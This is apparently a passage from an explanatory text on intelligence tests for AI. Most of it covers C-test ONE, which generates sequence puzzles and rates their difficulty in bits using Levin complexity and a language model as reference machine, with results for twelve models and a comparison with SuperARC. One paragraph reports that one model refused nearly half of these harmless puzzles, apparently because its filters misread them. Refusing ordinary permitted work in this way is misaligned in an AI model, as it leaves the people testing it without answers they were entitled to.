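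### Other ways to supply new tasks

Chollet also proposed turning existing games into tests of learning. A developer would train an agent on one game, and an independent tester would then give it several variants with new rules. The agent's score would depend on how much practice it needed to reach a set standard in each. For example, an agent that had learned the online battle game *Dota 2* with 16 characters would have to learn to play with new ones. New levels of the same game would not be enough, because the developer could prepare by training the agent on similar ones. In 2025 and 2026, Lance Ying and colleagues also proposed testing AI systems on novel games.

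Any fixed supply of games eventually becomes familiar. Chollet suggests a "teacher" program that keeps generating new tasks that are difficult but solvable for the system it is testing. The teacher would also have to keep learning and draw on an outside source such as the real world, or its tasks would become another family of tasks that a developer could cover in training.

ARC doesn't measure how difficult each new task is, although generalisation difficulty is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. He planned to estimate this difficulty from how well people do on each task, and then check whether the estimates agree with an approximation of his formula.

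## C-test ONE, which estimates the difficulty of new items in advance

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents C-test ONE, which produces new questions on demand and estimates the difficulty of each in bits before any person or machine has tried it. If AI systems overtake the people who write the tests, testers will need tasks that nobody can solve yet, and they can't use people's results to estimate how difficult those tasks are.

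Each question shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. The tester generates the sequence from a rule, which is fairly easy, but the system taking the test has to infer the rule from the sequence, which can be much harder. A weak model can therefore set and check questions that a stronger one can't answer.

### The original C-test and Levin complexity

Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the anYnt tests, and Neus Minaya-Collado published the original C-test in 1998. Its questions were letter sequences generated by programs in a very simple language. The difficulty of a sequence was its Levin complexity, Kt. Each program that prints the sequence has a total, its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and Kt is the lowest of these totals.

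The measure comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. The method tries all programs and gives shorter ones more running time. It finds a program of length ℓ that runs for τ steps after at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of that number, ℓ + log τ, so each extra bit doubles the search. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20 bits. A longer, 15-bit program that runs for only 8 steps scores 18.

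Unlike K, Levin complexity is computable, because once a tester knows one program that prints the sequence, only a finite number of programs could have a lower total, and each needs to be run only for a limited time. Levin complexity still depends on the reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that this dependence is limited to a constant only under the extra assumption that the machines can simulate each other in linear time.

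### When the visible terms determine the next one

A sequence puzzle is unfair if two equally simple rules lead to different answers. The C-test therefore required every question to be "unquestionable", meaning that the shortest and nearly shortest programs that produce the visible terms must all continue the sequence in the same way.

The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this requirement. The rule "nth letter n times" gives one a, two b's and three c's, so the next letter is c. The rule "one a, then each letter twice" produces the same five letters but continues with d. The two rules are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly right. A sixth letter would rule out one of them. The sequence a, b, c, a meets the requirement because every short program that fits it continues with b.

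Some program always fits the visible terms but then departs from the intended rule, such as "nth letter n times, but the sixth letter is z". C-test ONE sets its tolerance, δ, to the complexity of the simplest exception that the reference machine can express. Only rules within δ of the simplest one count as rivals, so the intended rule with an exception added is too complex to count.

Another kind of rival prints the visible terms and then a wrong one. It needs more bits as more terms are shown, while a real rule needs the same number. One question in the new test begins "b hook, e hook, j hook, h hook". Its rule squares the position, adds up the digits of the result and takes that letter of the alphabet, counting from b. For the fourth term, 4² = 16 and 1 + 6 = 7, and the seventh letter from b is h. A rival can block this question only if it needs at most 174.1 bits. Printing the terms takes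 about 105.7 bits plus 3.95 per term, so this rival can no longer block the question once 18 terms are visible.

A sequence is unquestionable once its past determines its continuation for anyone who prefers short rules and accepts the reference machine. If that machine had a very short command for "one a, then each letter twice", the letters a, b, b, c, c would clearly continue with d. Requiring unquestionability doesn't solve Hume's problem, because a process in nature may still follow a longer rule. But a tester chooses the processes and can discard any sequence whose continuation is still open.

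### A language model as the reference machine

The original test's simple machine had no knowledge of the world, so a program to continue a list of the days of the week would have had to spell them out. C-test ONE replaces that machine with a language model, and its programs are descriptions in ordinary English. The model runs a program by writing out its reasoning and then the next terms. The running time is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model uses.

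Descriptions made of predictable words cost fewer bits, as in Hutter's codes for comparing state maps. The difficulty of a question is the lowest value of

−log₂ P(description | visible terms) + log₂(number of tokens used)

over all descriptions that lead the model to the correct continuation. It is roughly the amount of help that the reference model needs beyond the visible terms, plus a charge for thinking time.

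If the visible terms are Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, the description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" should lead the model to continue with Albania and Greece. The five names make "Mediterranean" more probable, so the description takes fewer bits. A description with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits, and using 1,024 tokens adds 10, for a total of 30. Adding "except Albania" gives a rule that fits the same five countries, but the exception adds bits. For a sequence such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the model may need no description, and then only the thinking time counts.

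### From a rule to a finished question

Hernández-Orallo's main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on one modest graphics processor. A commercial model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the rules. He calls this role the composer. The process has four steps:

1. The composer writes a rule on a given theme, with a chosen number of facts to recall and operations to perform. One rule alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, which gives "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and so on.
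2. The same model follows the rule several times in a separate context, without access to its earlier work. The question survives only if the sequence comes out consistently.
3. The composer writes shorter versions of the rule, as well as rivals that fit the visible terms and then diverge. Qwen3-14B calculates the cost of each without seeing the sequence, because otherwise "repeat the terms above" would cost almost nothing. In the example, the cheapest version costs 131.5 bits and δ is 20.6, so every rival has to cost more than 152.1. With five visible terms, a rule that repeats them costs only 138.9. With 13, the cheapest rival costs 165.0, and the question passes.
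4. Qwen3-14B sees the visible terms together with various hints and has to produce up to 20 more terms, a step called certification. Without a hint, it returned to "sweet" after four tastes. The hint "5 basic tastes" costs 31.6 bits and led it to the fifth taste, umami. It used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits.

The models taking the test receive only the visible terms. Each gets three attempts per question, and an attempt counts as correct only if all five terms are right. On the question about tastes, 14 of 36 attempts were correct. The most common wrong answer matched Qwen3-14B's.

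### Results for twelve models

Of the 151 questions generated, 107 had rules that Gemini could follow consistently. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these were unquestionable, and the model certified 51. The twelve models tested on them ranged from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Accuracy, all twelve models | Accuracy, six strongest |
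|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The Spearman correlation between difficulty and accuracy was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This measure compares rankings and would be −1 if accuracy fell with every increase in difficulty. The correlation was −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning and −0.53 with Qwen3-8B, two other small reference models.

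Simpler measures did almost as well. The number of characters in the simplest rule had a correlation of −0.70. Leaving out the thinking time changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, because the measure uses the logarithm of time, and even a million tokens would add just 20 bits. The results support description length as a measure of difficulty, but they give little reason to prefer Levin complexity to Kolmogorov complexity for questions like these. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term because it may matter more in tasks that require much longer reasoning.

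Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which a fitted curve predicts it will answer correctly half the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this is 143 bits. The models' abilities had a Spearman correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many other tests. The index covers only ten of the twelve models, and these come from three companies. He gives no interval for this correlation, but a standard approximation for ten models gives one from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the agreement could be weak or almost perfect. For the Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, he reports +0.87 with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97.

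Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts at the unquestionable items, possibly because its safety filters misclassified the odd text as an attempt to get around them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two-fifths of the answers. The ability listed for Fable therefore partly reflects the other model's ability.

### Questions beyond the strongest model

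GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the twelve models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. Its fitted curve falls below one-third at 190 bits, and the most difficult question has 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two values a supra-intelligence window and presents it as room for measuring models much stronger than the reference machine.

Only ten questions lie in this range. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts. The 95% interval for that success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so its true rate could be above one-third. A single question, whose description spells out four short lists of words, sets the top of the range. Without it, the range would end at 303 bits.

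Every model failed every attempt at five of the ten questions, which are rated from 192 to 303 bits of difficulty, so the results can't show whether the 303-bit questions are harder than the 192-bit one. Those ratings remain predictions until some system starts to solve the questions.

One of the 303-bit questions begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours follow the seven snooker balls in order of value. The rule multiplies each colour's position by the ball's value, squares the result, sums the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. Brown is fourth and worth 4, so the steps give 16, 256, 13, 17 and 71. Even with 60 terms visible, describing this rule takes only 12 fewer bits, because the numbers give so few clues to how they were produced. The past terms determine the next one, but finding it may require an enormous search. Failing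 such a question may also show little about whether a model can find the patterns that matter in ordinary work.

A short description can be just as hard to find. "The first byte of a standard hash of each number" takes one line, but the resulting terms look random. The test contains no such questions because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash on its own and so can't certify them. A reference machine with programming tools could certify them, and might rate a practically impossible question as easy.

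### Descriptions and rivals that the search missed

Nobody can be sure of having found the description that takes the fewest bits, so every difficulty is an upper bound. One question starts "yra1, yra2, hcr3", using the first three letters of each month's name spelled backwards. Qwen3-14B certified it at 39.5 bits with the description "Month names reversed", but never tried "Months spelled backwards", which would have taken 37.2 bits.

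The errors can be larger for difficult questions. Two of the ten questions with estimates above 190 bits have descriptions that spell out whole lists, and the six strongest models answered these two correctly in 78% and 61% of attempts. A longer search lowered both difficulty estimates. But a tester should search equally hard on every question, because searching longer only where models did surprisingly well would use their results to set the difficulties.

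A missed rival, by contrast, lets an ambiguous question through. Hernández-Orallo found three such questions among the 51. In one, the rule repeats the words "mary had a little lamb", but the models continued the nursery rhyme. In another, the rule keeps only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the visible numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 all have one digit, so they also fit the ordinary sequence. Without these questions, the correlation with accuracy would be −0.84.

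The question about tastes may have the same flaw. A rule with "four basic tastes" fits all 13 visible terms and continues with "sweet". Adding "5" to the hint took less than one bit, so adding "four" to the rule would probably take far less than the tolerance of 20.6 bits. The composer wrote a rival with four tastes, but its wording took too many bits for it to block the question. If the question is flawed, the models that answered "sweet" gave a reasonable answer and got no credit.

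### One model's view of human culture

The difficulties depend on what the reference model knows and how well it reasons. The reversed months have a difficulty of 50 bits on Qwen3-14B, 114 on Qwen3-8B and 128 on Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the whole rule instead of a short hint. The questions are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, which Hernández-Orallo lists as a limitation. Testers could choose a different composer and reference machine for another language, but that would change the scale.

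The choice of reference machine affected the ranking of models much less than it affected the difficulties. All three reference machines ranked the twelve models almost identically, with Spearman correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This is reassuring, because artificial reference machines can put an agent that does nothing near the top. But all three are language models trained on large amounts of human text, so they may share the same biases.

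As with ARC's grid puzzles, developers could train on thousands of questions of the same type. Hernández-Orallo published his code and estimates that a new set of 100 valid questions costs about $140 in Gemini fees, plus testing.

### SuperARC and binary strings

SuperARC, a test that Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues published in 2026, tries to exclude cultural knowledge. According to Hernández-Orallo, who designed the competing test, it uses a fixed set of sequences, mostly of 0s and 1s, of increasing algorithmic complexity. Knowing about snooker or the days of the week doesn't help with these, so the test should be fairer to systems with different backgrounds. But it can't measure how well a system combines a new pattern with what it already knows, which most real tasks require. The fixed set can also leak into training data.

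Tests that use binary strings still need a reference machine and a clear answer. Printing a 20-bit string takes about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, so a rule is preferable only if it is shorter than that. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC doesn't require its sequences to be unquestionable, so some may have several defensible continuations. He also says SuperARC's main finding is that language models, when asked for the pattern, mostly give the equivalent of "print the sequence". This would be a poor answer for a long string with a simple rule, but it is the best answer available when no shorter program can produce the string.

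C-test ONE does the opposite, so it can use a much wider range of patterns. But a wrong answer may mean either that the model didn't find the pattern or that it lacked a fact. The test varies the number of facts and the number of operations separately, which could help to distinguish these two causes, but its 51 questions are spread over too many combinations to do so reliably.

### Sequences without actions

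*Tests of Machine Intelligence* criticised the original C-test because its environments are passive, and the new version has the same limitation. The parcel robot has to choose where to look, and its choices affect what it sees next and whether it can go back. In a sequence question, the tester has already collected the evidence and made sure it is sufficient. A model that does well on these questions might still explore poorly or make irreversible mistakes.

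Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. He would measure a game's difficulty by the Levin complexity of its solution, not of the game itself, so a complicated game with a trivial solution would count as easy.
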